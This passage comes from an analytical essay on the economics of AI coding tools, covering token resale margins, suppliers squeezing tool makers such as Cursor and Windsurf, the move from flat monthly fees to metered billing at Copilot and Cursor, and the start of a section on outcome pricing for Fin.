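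Even free hosting might pay for itself by keeping customers longer. Someone who has finished building an app has little reason to keep paying for an agent, but still has to keep the app online. At the same monthly price, Replit would earn as much from each customer as Lovable if its customers stayed about 50% longer. Sacra thinks the bundle improves retention but doesn't say by how much.

### Would growth or cheaper models cure the losses?

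Growth alone does very little for a company that resells tokens, because the margin formula doesn't include the number of customers. A tool maker with seven light users for every heavy one loses 23 cents on each dollar of revenue whether it has a thousand subscribers or a million. This is a reason to doubt the optimists' view that Cursor's losses are the usual cost of growing quickly.

Size helps a tool maker mostly by making it worthwhile to replace rented models with its own. Suppose a company could spend $200 million a year on training a model that would do a fifth of its work at a third of the price. If its token bill were $500 million, the model would save $67 million a year, which is less than the training cost. If the bill were $4 billion, the model would save $533 million. Cursor was large enough to try this in 2026, but most tool makers are not.

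Cheaper tokens are a better reason for optimism, although people change their habits in response. If the price per token halved and usage stayed the same, the tool maker with seven light users for every heavy one would go from a margin of −23% to 39%. If the heavy user responded by running three times as many tasks, the margin would instead fall to −61%, because the token bill would rise while the plan's price stayed at $20.

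Competition may also force a tool maker to pass its savings on to customers. When Cursor announced its sale to SpaceX, it said it would build models that are cheaper to run and that customers would get "more capable models at lower cost". If prices fall as fast as costs, the margin stays the same.

Pessimists think the weakness is resale itself, and they are right about the size of the margin. To earn the 75% margin that is normal for subscription software, a company has to charge four times its costs. A tool maker would have to charge $10.60 for the task that costs it $2.65, and few customers would accept that for long when they could buy the same tokens from Anthropic for $2.65. The model developer, at its average margin, can serve the heavy user's 60 tasks for about $24, so it loses about $4 on a $20 plan where the tool maker loses $139.

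A tool maker can escape this only by doing the same work with fewer or cheaper tokens than the customer would use alone. On Cognition's figures, it could charge $2.68, which is what Fable 5.1 costs by itself, spend $1.43 on the job, and keep 47% of the price. This margin comes from the harness rather than a markup on someone else's tokens, and it lasts only until the model developers' own tools can do the job for as little.

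The evidence so far partly supports both views. Cursor's worst losses came from flat-price plans that felt unlimited, and a company can fix that by charging for use. Replit and Lovable charge customers more for heavier use, and both had positive margins when the estimates were made. But Cursor reached a gross profit partly by replacing rented models with its own, so its recovery is weak evidence that a company can cover its costs through resale alone. None of the three has come near the margins of ordinary software, and I don't expect a pure reseller to do so.

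A low margin can still support a business if sales are large enough. Cursor had about 700 employees by June 2026, according to 鲍. If each costs $400,000 a year, which is a guess, the total is $280 million. At a run rate of $4 billion, a gross margin of 20% would bring in $800 million, which would cover payroll and leave $520 million for training models and finding customers. With the same staff and margin, the company would need $1.4 billion of revenue to cover payroll, and Cursor's run rate was below that at the end of 2025.

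## What happens when the model supplier sells a rival tool?

Cursor buys tokens from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with it by selling Claude Code and Codex to the same programmers. A supplier that sells its own tool can charge less for it than a rival tool maker pays for tokens alone, or it can stop selling tokens to that rival.

### The squeeze

According to OpenAI's manual, a programmer can pay for Codex by subscription or by the token, using an API key. The Pro subscription starts at $100 a month and allows five or twenty times as much use as the cheaper Plus plan. A tool maker that builds on OpenAI's models can pay only by the token.

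Suppose a programmer runs 200 of the 50-step coding tasks a month, about ten every working day. The tokens cost a tool maker $530 at list price on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic produces them for about $78 at its average margin. Suppose also that Anthropic's own tool costs $200 a month and its usage limits allow this much work.

| Monthly figures for one programmer | Anthropic's own tool | Tool maker that matches the price | Tool maker that breaks even |
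|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer pays | $200 | $200 | $530 |
| Seller's cost of tokens | $78 | $530 | $530 |
| Seller's gross profit | $122 | –$330 | $0 |
| Anthropic's gross profit | $122 | $452 | $452 |

The tool maker would need a 62% discount on its tokens to break even at $200. Economists call this a margin squeeze. A common test is whether the supplier's own product would make money if it paid what its rivals pay. It would lose $330 a month on this customer.

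Anthropic gains almost four times as much on this programmer by selling to the tool maker as it would from its own subscription. It spends $78 on the tokens either way, so only the revenue differs. Selling through a tool maker brings in more whenever the tool maker's token bill exceeds the subscription price, which happens here above about 75 tasks a month.

Heavy users save the most by subscribing, so Claude Code tends to attract the people who would bring Anthropic more money if they used Claude through Cursor. Anthropic presumably accepts this because a tool maker such as Cursor can steer its customers to another company's model, while people who work in Claude Code will mostly keep using Claude.

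It is hard to establish how much cheaper real subscriptions are. In *SpaceX says it has agreement to acquire Cursor for $60B*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, an anonymous commenter claimed that matching a $200 Codex subscription takes thousands of dollars in Cursor, but this is an anecdote, probably from a very heavy user. Some programmers used to connect Cursor to their personal Claude subscriptions, until Anthropic blocked this in January 2026 and left them with API keys. This is better evidence that subscriptions are cheaper, because neither side would have had much reason to bother if subscriptions and API access had cost the same.

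Suppliers can also ease the pressure on tool makers by cutting prices. Palazzolo's *The Power of Defaults* described Cursor and similar companies as hurting because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly held their model prices steady. But Anthropic's cut in cache prices in September 2026 helped tool makers more than it helped Claude Code subscribers, because it applied only to metered tokens.

### Customers who left, and what they pay now

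The squeeze should be weakest among large companies, because Anthropic charges most of them by the token too. Some of them have moved to Claude Code anyway. Cursor switched most of its customers to usage-based billing in 2025, and *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes what happened when those customers' contracts came up for renewal.

At one IT consulting firm, 800 Cursor licences cost about $200,000 for the year that ended in May 2026, or $21 a month each. Cursor then asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage, or $156 a month each. The firm bargained the price down to $250,000. The drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva both faced renewal prices about five times higher than the year before. Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, said, "I get a better deal with Claude Code."

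The consulting firm expects to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, 40 times its new Cursor contract, after paying it almost nothing in 2025. Some of that is probably for work other than programming, but the increase is too large for saving money to explain why the firm shifted its spending.

The renewal is also bad for Cursor. If the $1.5 million price reflected Cursor's real token costs plus a 20% markup, the tokens would cost Cursor $1.25 million. It would then lose $1 million a year on a $250,000 contract unless the firm also accepted a much lower allowance.

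### Windsurf loses Claude

In June 2025 Anthropic stopped supplying Claude directly to Windsurf, another AI code editor, with less than five days' notice. News had just come out that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Cuts Windsurf’s Claude Access Following OpenAI Acquisition Reports*, Windsurf was willing to pay for all the capacity it needed. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had limited computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting partnerships.

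Windsurf's customers could still use Claude with their own API keys, and Windsurf offered them Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. After OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf, which then regained access to Claude. Windsurf's users needed about as much computing after the sale as before it, so Anthropic's real objection was probably to OpenAI owning Windsurf.

### Claude Code overtakes Cursor

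In Cursor's early days, its purchases made up 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee cited by 鲍. Before Anthropic launched Claude Code, its executives privately assured Cursor's managers that the tool was more of a research project than a major commercial product.

By February 2026 Claude Code's revenue run rate was about $500 million ahead of Cursor's, and developers were posting on social media that they had cancelled Cursor and switched to Claude Code. Cursor's managers also remembered what had happened to Windsurf.

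Cursor's run rate still roughly doubled between February and May, if Sacra's estimate for May is right. Claude Code may have taken sales that Cursor would otherwise have made, but the market was growing fast enough for both to grow. So far, the pressure on Cursor has been clearer in its margins than in its sales.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

On August 28, 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to the tool on November 12. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company was not confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It cites the conduct of two Elon Musk companies that are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI accuses Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought it, and Musk admitted under oath that xAI, which develops the Grok models, had violated OpenAI's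 terms.

Cursor's contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI chose the latest date the contract allowed, 76 days away, but it also refused to supply any future models, so Cursor would not get Astra, OpenAI's next flagship.

The violation that Musk admitted was distillation. The market research firm IDC points out in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. But a coding tool collects a huge amount of model output on the tasks Grok needed to get better at. Musk had also posted that recent versions of Grok improved after training on a large amount of Cursor data, according to 鲍. That data need not have included answers from OpenAI's models, but it makes the worry about distillation reasonable.

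OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because Cursor was a leading alternative to Codex for programmers who wanted OpenAI's models. IDC expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex and weaken Cursor.

Neither side had much money at stake. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk replied, "I couldn't care less." Cursor said that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of its users' traffic. If Cursor spent $4 billion a year on models, in proportion to traffic, OpenAI would have given up about $200 million a year.

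Within hours Anthropic said it would add computing to support Claude in Cursor. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) argues that Anthropic's terms gave it broader grounds than OpenAI had for dropping Cursor, but that Anthropic was buying computing from Cursor's new owner. IDC also finds it plausible that this is why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, and Anthropic's accounts support the explanation. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion that quarter on expensive short-term contracts because it was short of machines. The shortage was probably one reason it kept supplying Cursor, although Anthropic had given a shortage of computing as its reason for cutting off Windsurf in 2025.

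OpenAI then changed its mind. On December 3, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that a new deal with SpaceX keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed.

Anthropic and OpenAI had supplied both Windsurf and Cursor while selling rival products. Windsurf and Cursor received notice of a cutoff because of who was buying them, not because they competed with the supplier's own tool. Until it tries to sell itself, an independent tool maker probably faces more risk from its suppliers' prices than from a sudden cutoff.

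### Training a cheaper model

A tool maker that owns a model pays what the model costs to run instead of another company's list price. According to 鲍, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent all-staff meeting on January 5, 2026, and said the company had to build its own AI model. Cursor already had some specialised models, but it now set out to build a much more capable version of Composer, its family of coding models, starting from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi.

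Starting from a published model saves much of the cost of training. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May, on Moonshot's Kimi model, and says it did more than 85% of the work itself. Moonshot can't withdraw the version of Kimi that Cursor already has, but it could stop publishing new ones.

Suppose a tool maker's own model runs a task for 29 cents, which is what the task's 3.5 million tokens would cost at October's average price for open-weight models on OpenRouter. To break even at $200 a month on the programmer with 200 monthly tasks, the tool maker would have to send 140 of those tasks to its own model and only 60 to Fable. This works only if customers are satisfied with the cheaper model on most of their work.

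Some customers may object to Composer because it was built on a Chinese model. The investor Tunguz cites a finding by NIST, the US standards agency, that Chinese models were 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking, in which text planted in a file or web page makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. Microsoft and News Corp have banned Chinese models. Cursor's further training may have reduced this weakness in Composer, but a cautious customer would want to see test results.

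### Many models, or the customer's own key

Cursor could dismiss OpenAI's notice because it offered models from several suppliers. Having several suppliers protects a tool maker if it loses one. It also helps when the best model changes, because a customer can switch between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, for example, without changing tools.

Offering models from several suppliers does much less to relieve the squeeze. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same headline prices, so a tool maker that switches from one to the other still faces a high bill.

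A tool maker can also let customers bring their own API keys. The customer then pays the model developer directly for tokens, and the tool maker charges only for its software, which removes its margin problem. A customer who runs 60 tasks a month on a $20 plan would pay the tool maker $20 and Anthropic $159, or $179 in total. That is hard to sell to someone who has been paying $20, or who can get a subscription from Anthropic.

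Keys also cover only part of the product. According to OpenAI's help page for Cursor users, a customer's key works for chat and agents running on the programmer's own machine, but not for autocomplete, automatic model selection, cloud agents or Cursor's command-line tool. A tool maker needs automatic selection to save money by sending easy work to cheap models.

The same page recommends installing Codex as an extension in Cursor. A programmer who does that uses OpenAI's agent in Cursor's window and pays OpenAI for it.

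### Selling to a company with computers

Cursor had the users and the data to train better models, but it lacked the chips. In April 2026 it gave SpaceX an option to buy it for $60 billion. If the purchase didn't go ahead, SpaceX would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion fee and $8.5 billion of free computing, according to 鲍. SpaceX used the option in June. It paid entirely in its own shares, priced at their average over the seven trading days before closing, according to the regulatory filing cited in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026).

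The price was about twice Cursor's November 2025 valuation of $29.3 billion, so the squeeze clearly did not ruin its shareholders. But 鲍 also reports that Cursor had repeatedly struggled to raise money. Investors who worry about a company's suppliers may not want to fund it for long, even if its sales are growing fast.

SpaceX gave Cursor access to what Cursor calls the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips that train and run models. The two companies had built Grok 4.5 together by July, and they released Grok 4.6 two days before the purchase closed.

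Cursor lost some of its independence in the sale. The sale triggered the clause that let OpenAI cancel, and on December 1 SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, points out that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models. A programmer might now reasonably wonder whether the tool picks Grok because it is the best model for the job or because SpaceX owns it.

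### Do free harnesses cut the bill by 97%?

Customers can also replace commercial tools with open-source harnesses, which are free to download and connect to whichever model the customer chooses. In July Constantin reported that some companies were replacing both Cursor and Claude Code this way and cutting their AI coding bills by as much as 97%.

A free harness alone can't save customers that much, because they still pay for tokens. If a tool maker charges 20% above cost, the 50-step task on Fable 5.2 costs the customer $3.18. A free harness that uses the same model removes the markup, so the task costs $2.65, or 17% less.

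A larger saving has to come mostly from a cheaper model. At the average price of open-weight models, the same number of tokens would cost 29 cents, a saving of 91%. A 97% saving would mean a bill of less than 10 cents, so the customer would also need to use only a third of the tokens or find a model far cheaper than average. That is possible for simple work, and the words "as much as" mean that 97% is the best case.

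| The 50-step task | Customer's bill | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial tool with 20% markup, Fable 5.2 | $3.18 | – |
| Free harness, Fable 5.2 | $2.65 | 17% |
| Free harness, open-weight model | $0.29 | 91% |
| Free harness, open-weight model that needs 100 steps | $1.01 | 68% |
| Free harness, Fable 5.2, caching fault that adds 75% | $4.64 | –46% |

The last row uses the fault that Zhang and colleagues described in Hermes-Agent. The customer also has to pay for the time someone spends noticing and fixing such a fault. If a programmer paid $100 an hour needs two more minutes to check the cheap model's work, the extra checking costs $3.33, which is more than the $2.89 saved.

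The harness, the software around the model, determines how many tokens a task uses. Constantin's conclusion that it is now the most expensive part of AI coding is true only in that sense. Free harnesses still threaten tool makers, because customers have no reason to pay for token savings if a free program saves as many tokens.

### Must one company own both the model and the tool?

The arithmetic of the squeeze and Cursor's history both suggest that a tool company must build its own model. In December 2025, Cursor's CEO, Truell, compared the model developers' tools to an engine with a concept car around it, and Cursor to a complete car (TechCrunch, *Why Cursor's CEO believes OpenAI, Anthropic competition won't crush his startup*). A month later he was telling staff that they had to build a model of their own, and by April Cursor had agreed to the SpaceX option.

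A company that makes both the model and the tool can also train the model on the way its own harness searches files, calls tools and runs tests. An outside tool maker can't do this with a rented model. IDC thinks such training can produce performance advantages, but it gives no measurements. Cognition's results with Devin Fusion, which nearly matched Fable 5.1 at about half the cost, are evidence against such an advantage.

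Owning a model doesn't protect a company if the model isn't good enough. Musk's xAI spent $12.7 billion on equipment in 2025 and had revenue of $3.2 billion, mostly from the social network X. Its models' weekly usage on OpenRouter fell from nearly 6 trillion tokens in November 2025 to 0.6 trillion by April, according to Tunguz. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that Musk told the staff SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors. SpaceX therefore needed Cursor's programmers at least as much as Cursor needed SpaceX's chips.

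IDC thinks the market underrates Grok 4.6, citing the model's growing number of users inside Cursor. But SpaceX owns Cursor and can put Grok in front of every user, so its popularity there is weak evidence of quality. Its share in coding tools that SpaceX doesn't own would be more convincing.

The claim that only companies with both will survive therefore goes too far. IDC judges that none of the combined companies has a decisive lead, and Cognition was still growing quickly in the summer without a leading model of its own, though it was also burning a lot of cash. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that a tool maker needs a cheap model it controls for routine work, and enough suppliers for the rest that it could manage without one of them. Cursor met both conditions by August 2026, at least for the loss of OpenAI, though losing Claude would have been much harder.

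## Why are fixed monthly fees giving way to metered charges?

Most coding tools began with a fixed monthly fee, the usual way to sell software. Suppose a tool maker has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Eighty of them each use $5 of tokens a month, fifteen use $25, and five use $200 because they run agents on long tasks. The total cost is $1,775, so the tool maker keeps $225 of its $2,000 in revenue.

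The five heaviest users bring in 5% of the revenue and cause 56% of the cost. If they double their use, the seller loses $775. If half of the light users leave, it loses $375. Smaller changes would also wipe out the profit, such as a 23% increase in the heavy users' use or two more sign-ups like them. A new heavy user adds $20 to revenue, the same as a light one, so sales can keep rising while the plan starts to lose money.

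### Copilot's requests

GitHub Copilot had this problem on a very large scale. In June 2025, GitHub began enforcing monthly allowances of "premium requests" for the more advanced models (GitHub, 2025). Paid plans still included unlimited chat and agent use with two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

A request is a poor billing unit for agents, since a quick question and a session of several hours could use the same amount of the allowance. In May 2026 Theo Browne, a developer who runs a rival AI chat service, tested this on Copilot. According to nocode.tech's *GitHub Copilot's Usage-Based Billing Is Six Weeks Old* (2026), Browne gave 50 simultaneous sessions unsolvable cryptography puzzles and told them to keep going. One ran for more than 16 hours and used 111 million input tokens and 1.6 million output tokens. Browne estimated that the test used $15,000 to $46,000 of computing on one $40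 subscription.

The estimate probably overstates what Microsoft spent. At Claude Opus 5's list prices, that long session would cost about $595 without caching, but only about $95 if nearly all the input came from the cache. Fifty such sessions would cost roughly $4,800 to $30,000, and list prices include the model developer's profit. But even $4,800 is about 120 times the price of the plan.

Almost nobody uses Copilot like that, but ordinary use had become expensive too. GitHub wrote in April 2026 that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than the plan's price. It stopped accepting new subscribers to its Pro, Pro+ and Student plans, and removed Anthropic's Opus models from the $10 Pro plan. It also tightened its per-session and weekly token limits, which applied on top of the request allowance, so a subscriber with plenty of requests left could still have to wait. Subscribers could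 cancel by May 20 and get a refund.

### One credit, one cent

As a more lasting solution, GitHub announced on April 27 that from June 1 it would bill every Copilot plan by the token, at the API prices of whichever model the customer used (Foley, 2026). GitHub (2026) said that it had absorbed much of the rising cost of inference and that the old system was "no longer sustainable". It also hoped that metering would let it relax its limits on heavy users.

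Copilot converts the cost of tokens into AI credits, each worth one cent. Plan prices stayed the same, and each plan at first included credits equal to its price, so $10 a month bought $10 of use. Users worried that the credits would not last a month. In May GitHub (2026) responded with a second, flexible allotment for individual plans and a new $100 plan called Max.

| Plan | Monthly price | Base credits | Flexible credits | Total | 50-step tasks at Fable 5.2's list price |
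|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $5 | $15 | 5 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $31 | $70 | 26 |
| Max | $100 | $100 | $100 | $200 | 75 |

GitHub promises never to change the base credits, but it can adjust the flexible ones as model prices and efficiency change. This lets it raise the real price without changing the advertised one. If GitHub withdrew the flexible credits, a Max subscriber who uses the whole allowance would get half as much for the same $100.

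The flexible credits also limit GitHub's losses to $5 a month on a Pro subscriber and $100 on a Max subscriber, even if GitHub pays full list price for every token. The real losses must be smaller, because some subscribers don't use all their credits and unused credits expire at the end of the month. GitHub's cost per token is probably also below list price, at least for models that Microsoft runs itself.

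Paid plans still include unlimited completions, the suggestions that appear as a programmer types, but chat, agents and code review use credits. Until June, GitHub let subscribers who ran out of premium requests continue with a cheaper model. Now, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, a subscriber who runs out of credits can wait until the next month, set a budget for extra use, or upgrade. Upgrading is often the better deal. A Pro subscriber who has used all $15 of credits can pay $29 to move to Pro+ and get another $55 of use, compared with $29 of use for the same money without upgrading.

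Companies pay $19 a month for a Business seat and $39 for an Enterprise seat, and again get credits equal to the price. They can pool these credits across seats. If nine people in a team of ten with Business seats use $5 each and the tenth uses $145, the total is exactly the $190 included. Without pooling, the team would pay $126 extra for the tenth person while $126 of the others' credits expired.

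To soften the change, GitHub raised the included credits to $30 for existing Business customers and $70 for Enterprise customers from June to August. An Enterprise seat's allowance was due to fall by 44% when the offer ended.

Annual subscribers kept the old system until their plans ran out, but GitHub made each request use more of their allowance. Neowin's *It's official* (2026) reported that a request to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would use six premium requests instead of one, so an allowance that had covered 300 such requests would now cover 50.

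### What subscribers did

GitHub had offered a preview of the new bills in May, so the change was not a complete surprise. The preview showed Struyf, a developer who writes at Eliostruyf.com, about €600 a month in extra charges for a period that included a holiday. In *GitHub Copilot's metered billing*, Struyf still welcomed the change and described the flat rate as a subsidy from Microsoft.

Many others were angry, and TechSpot collected their complaints in June. One prompt to build a Minesweeper game with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, used 94 credits, so a Pro subscriber could run it 15 times a month. Someone else spent 5,000 credits, or $50, on a couple of changes to a project. Costs depended heavily on the model. A million output tokens cost $1.25 with GPT-5.4 nano and $30 with GPT-5.5.

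Some developers adapted. Henri Kinnunen got through a productive day on 161 credits by asking for small, deliberate changes. Neil Hewitt warned against keeping one chat going for three days, a habit whose cost the old system had hidden.

The only estimate of how much more developers expect to pay comes from nocode.tech, which reports a tally of 340 developers' accounts on social media and forums. Of these, 41% expected no change, 33% expected to pay an extra $20 to $100 a month, 17% $100 to $300, 7% $300 to $750, and 2% more than $750. If we take the middle of each band, and $750 for the highest, the average increase is about $106 a month, and the top 9% of developers account for about half of the total increase. The pattern among the 100 invented subscribers is very similar.

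I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages. The accounts date from the first week of June, but the first invoices arrived around June 30, so most of the figures must be projections. People who are happy with their bills also rarely post about them. According to GitHub's documentation, individual subscribers have to set a budget before they can go beyond their credits, so nocode.tech's warning that GitHub sets no spending cap by default seems to be wrong for them. They were more likely to run out of credits than to receive an unexpectedly large bill.

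### Copilot's revenue since June

The threats to leave did not stop Copilot's revenue from growing. In July Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had "accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter", with more business seats and significant revenue from metered use. If that means revenue rose 60%, the rise is surprisingly large, because metering applied only to the last month of the quarter. If April and May had each brought in as much as an average month of the previous quarter, June would have had to bring in 2.8 times that amount. New business seats probably explain part of the rise.

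By late October, customers were using more than twice as many credits on GitHub's agents as when metering began, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That figure includes credits that come with a plan, so revenue may not have doubled. Copilot also helped revenue from Microsoft's business subscriptions beat expectations. Demand for coding agents was growing quickly everywhere, and Microsoft might have sold even more at a flat price.

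Microsoft mentioned growth in business seats but not in individual plans, so many individuals could have cancelled without affecting these figures much. The 66% gross margin Microsoft reported for July to September is for its whole cloud business, so we still don't know whether Copilot pays its way.

GitHub was confident enough in the system to reopen sales. Individuals could sign up again from June 17, and companies that pay by card from September 1. But GitHub (2026) now charges such a company for each seat before the user gets access, and may ask for further payment when the company exceeds its included credits. That should protect GitHub from customers who run up a large bill and never pay.

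Microsoft is also extending metering to office workers. From December 1, its Copilot Business plan for small and midsize companies allows metered use by default, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month (Millward 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expects these customers to adopt metered use more slowly than programmers did.

### Cursor changed first

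Cursor had made much the same change a year before Copilot. Its $20 plan used to include 500 fast requests a month, or 4 cents per request. If an agent used a dollar's worth of tokens to answer one, Cursor lost 96 cents. In June 2025 it replaced the requests with $20 of model use at API prices. Some subscribers used up the $20 much sooner than they expected and were charged extra.

On July 4 Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, apologised in a blog post for explaining the change badly, and Cursor refunded unexpected charges from the previous three weeks. But it kept the new pricing, arguing that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. GitHub made essentially the same argument ten months later.

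Large companies faced the price increases when they renewed their contracts in 2026. The consulting firm Constantin described negotiated away nearly all of the increase Cursor asked for. Individual subscribers can only pay, use less or leave, but metered prices don't fully protect a seller from heavy use by customers large enough to bargain.

### Why Claude and Codex still have flat plans

Anthropic and OpenAI still sell monthly subscriptions to programmers, but they limit how much subscribers can use. In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits on Claude to its existing limit, which resets every five hours. It expected the weekly limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, and said one subscriber on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of Claude. OpenAI set similar limits on Codex, and in October 2025 it began selling credits to subscribers who reached them.

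A model developer can afford a flat fee much more easily than a tool maker can. If the 100 subscribers used the same number of tokens but bought their plans from Anthropic, the tokens, with a list price of $1,775, would cost Anthropic about $266 at its average margin. Anthropic would keep $1,734, compared with the tool maker's $225. The five heaviest users would have to increase their use more than twelvefold before the plan lost money.

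This suggests that the limits on Claude come more from a shortage of machines than from losses on subscriptions, at least since Anthropic's margins improved. GitHub also cited reliability as a reason for its session limits, which it set mainly to prevent overload at busy times.

The developers' flat plans may not last in their current form. In April 2026 Anthropic seemed about to make $100 a month the starting price for Claude Code, then backed off (Willison, 2026, *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans*). Claude Code remained available on the $20 plan.

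Automated use is the greatest threat to a flat fee. A programmer who works eight hours a day uses a tool for about 168 hours a month, while a program can run for all 720 hours in the month. If it also runs 50 sessions at once, as Browne's did, it can use the tool for more than 200 times as many hours as the programmer. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped outside harnesses, most prominently the open-source OpenCode, from logging in with customers' Claude subscriptions, so people who wanted to use Claude through those programs had to pay by the token.

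Since October 27, GitHub has let companies' own agents use Copilot without being attached to any employee's account. The company pays for this use, subject to its budgets (GitHub, 2026). Its owners can see how much each agent has spent and cut it off.

### Who pays when someone uses more?

The pricing method determines who pays for heavy use and what the seller gains by using fewer tokens.

| Way of charging | Who bears the risk of heavy use | How predictable the bill is | Seller's reason to save tokens |
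|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee, no limit | Seller | Completely | Very strong, since it keeps every dollar saved |
| Fixed fee with usage limits | Seller up to the limit, then the customer, who has to wait | Completely, but the amount of work is not | Strong up to the limit |
| Prepaid credits | Seller up to the allowance, then the customer | Good until the credits run out | Strong at first, weak for extra use |
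| Tokens | Customer | Poor | Weak, and negative if the seller adds a markup |
| Seat fee plus metered use | Customer, for use above the allowance | Fair, with a budget | Mixed |

The last column matters more than customers may realise. Suppose a tool maker adds 20% to the cost of tokens. On the 50-step task, which costs $2.65 on Claude Fable 5.2, it earns 53 cents. If its engineers halve the tokens the task uses, it earns 27 cents. If a caching fault raises the cost by 75%, the customer pays for the mistake and the tool maker earns an extra 40 cents. Under a flat fee, the tool maker would lose $1.99 on the same fault, so it would have a strong reason to find it.

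A flat fee can push the seller to cut spending too far, by choosing a weaker model or giving the model less of the code to read, and the customer may only notice that the answers have got worse. Metering removes that temptation, but the customer then has to watch the bill.

Competition limits the harm from both. Microsoft still promotes ways to spend fewer credits, such as Copilot Fusion, which divides work among several models and, Microsoft says, costs up to 77% less. GitHub also gives subscribers a 10% discount on model costs when they let Copilot choose the model, which can benefit GitHub too. Customers pay the model's API price for extra credits, so GitHub earns little from reselling another company's tokens unless it buys them at a discount. It can earn more when the work goes to Microsoft's own coding model, which 3 million Copilot users tried in a single month.

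Prepaid credits are a compromise, but they make prices harder to understand. A subscriber whose plan includes 1,500 credits can't tell how many bugs they will fix. Bai and colleagues found that token use varies widely between attempts at the same problem, so past use is only a rough guide. According to nocode.tech, David Ramel, a journalist at *Visual Studio Magazine*, lost 82% of a month's Pro credits in one day to a formatting agent that went wrong.

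### The case for a flat fee

Flat fees attract customers because people like to know what they will pay, and they try more things with a tool when another attempt costs nothing. Some of those experiments turn into habits that a seller can charge more for later. The nocode.tech article argues that services with predictable subscriptions have an advantage because their customers don't need to worry about the bill from a runaway agent. The article is written for people who build apps on such services, which gives it some reason to favour them, but Copilot's users did have this worry.

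Tunguz treats cheap plans as a marketing cost. In his hypothetical company, the $20 and $50 plans attract 77% of paying users but bring in only 15% of revenue, and nearly all the rest comes from plans at $500 and $1,500. The company can lose money on its cheap plans for a while if enough subscribers upgrade. Tunguz suggests limiting the heaviest users in the meantime, but the company eventually has to decide whether the cheap plans are still worth the cost.

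Flat fees also let light users pay for heavy ones, and this can be very profitable if the seller limits the heavy ones. In the first example, the 80 light users pay $1,600 for $400 of tokens. The table shows what the seller would keep each month from the same 100 people under four plans:

| What the seller keeps | As described | Heaviest five double their use | Half the light users leave | Heaviest five leave |
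|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20, no limit | $225 | –$775 | –$375 | $1,125 |
| $20, use limited to $60 of tokens | $925 | $925 | $325 | $1,125 |
| Tokens only, at cost plus 20% | $355 | $555 | $315 | $155 |
| $20 with $20 of tokens, then extra tokens at cost | $1,200 | $1,200 | $600 | $1,200 |

Charging only for tokens is the safest plan, but it earns much less than a flat fee with a limit because the seller gives up what light users overpay. The fourth plan, which resembles Copilot's business plans, is the most profitable even though it makes nothing on extra use. Its profitability probably explains why sellers are keeping the monthly fee and adding a meter. A flexible allotment like the one in Copilot's individual plans would reduce the profit slightly, because $10 of free extra use per subscriber would cost the seller $125.

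These figures are based on people continuing to buy the plan and use it the same way, which favors the seller. A heavy user whose bill rises from $20 to $200 may well leave, although under the fourth plan the seller would lose no profit. The seller depends on its light users, who pay $20 for tokens they could buy for $5 with an API key. If they all left, the fourth plan would make no profit. Copilot's unlimited code completions, which probably cost GitHub very little, give these users a reason to keep paying.

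## Can agent platforms, and those who sell through them, earn money?

Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions for other companies, costs 99 cents for each query it settles and usually nothing when it fails. Under this model, called outcome pricing, the seller pays for the tokens whether or not the agent succeeds, whereas under token billing the customer pays even for the agent's failures.

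Intercom, the maker of Fin, renamed itself after the agent. In June 2026 Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, agreed to buy the company for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). It has since completed the purchase.

### What counts as a resolved query

According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution means the customer asks for no more help after the agent's last answer. Intercom calls the resolution confirmed if the customer writes something like "Ok thanks" and assumed if the customer leaves. It charges 99 cents for either.

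Intercom used to charge only for Fin's resolutions. In late 2025, according to My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?*, it began to charge for "outcomes", which include some queries that a person has to finish. A shop might set Fin up to collect an order number and a photo of the broken item before passing the customer to staff, and it pays 99 cents when Fin does this correctly. Intercom argues that the customer wanted this handoff from Fin too. That is fair when the shop designed the handoff, but the number of billed outcomes is no longer the number of solved problems.

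These are the main cases in the help pages published by Fin and Intercom:

| How the conversation ends | Does Fin charge? |
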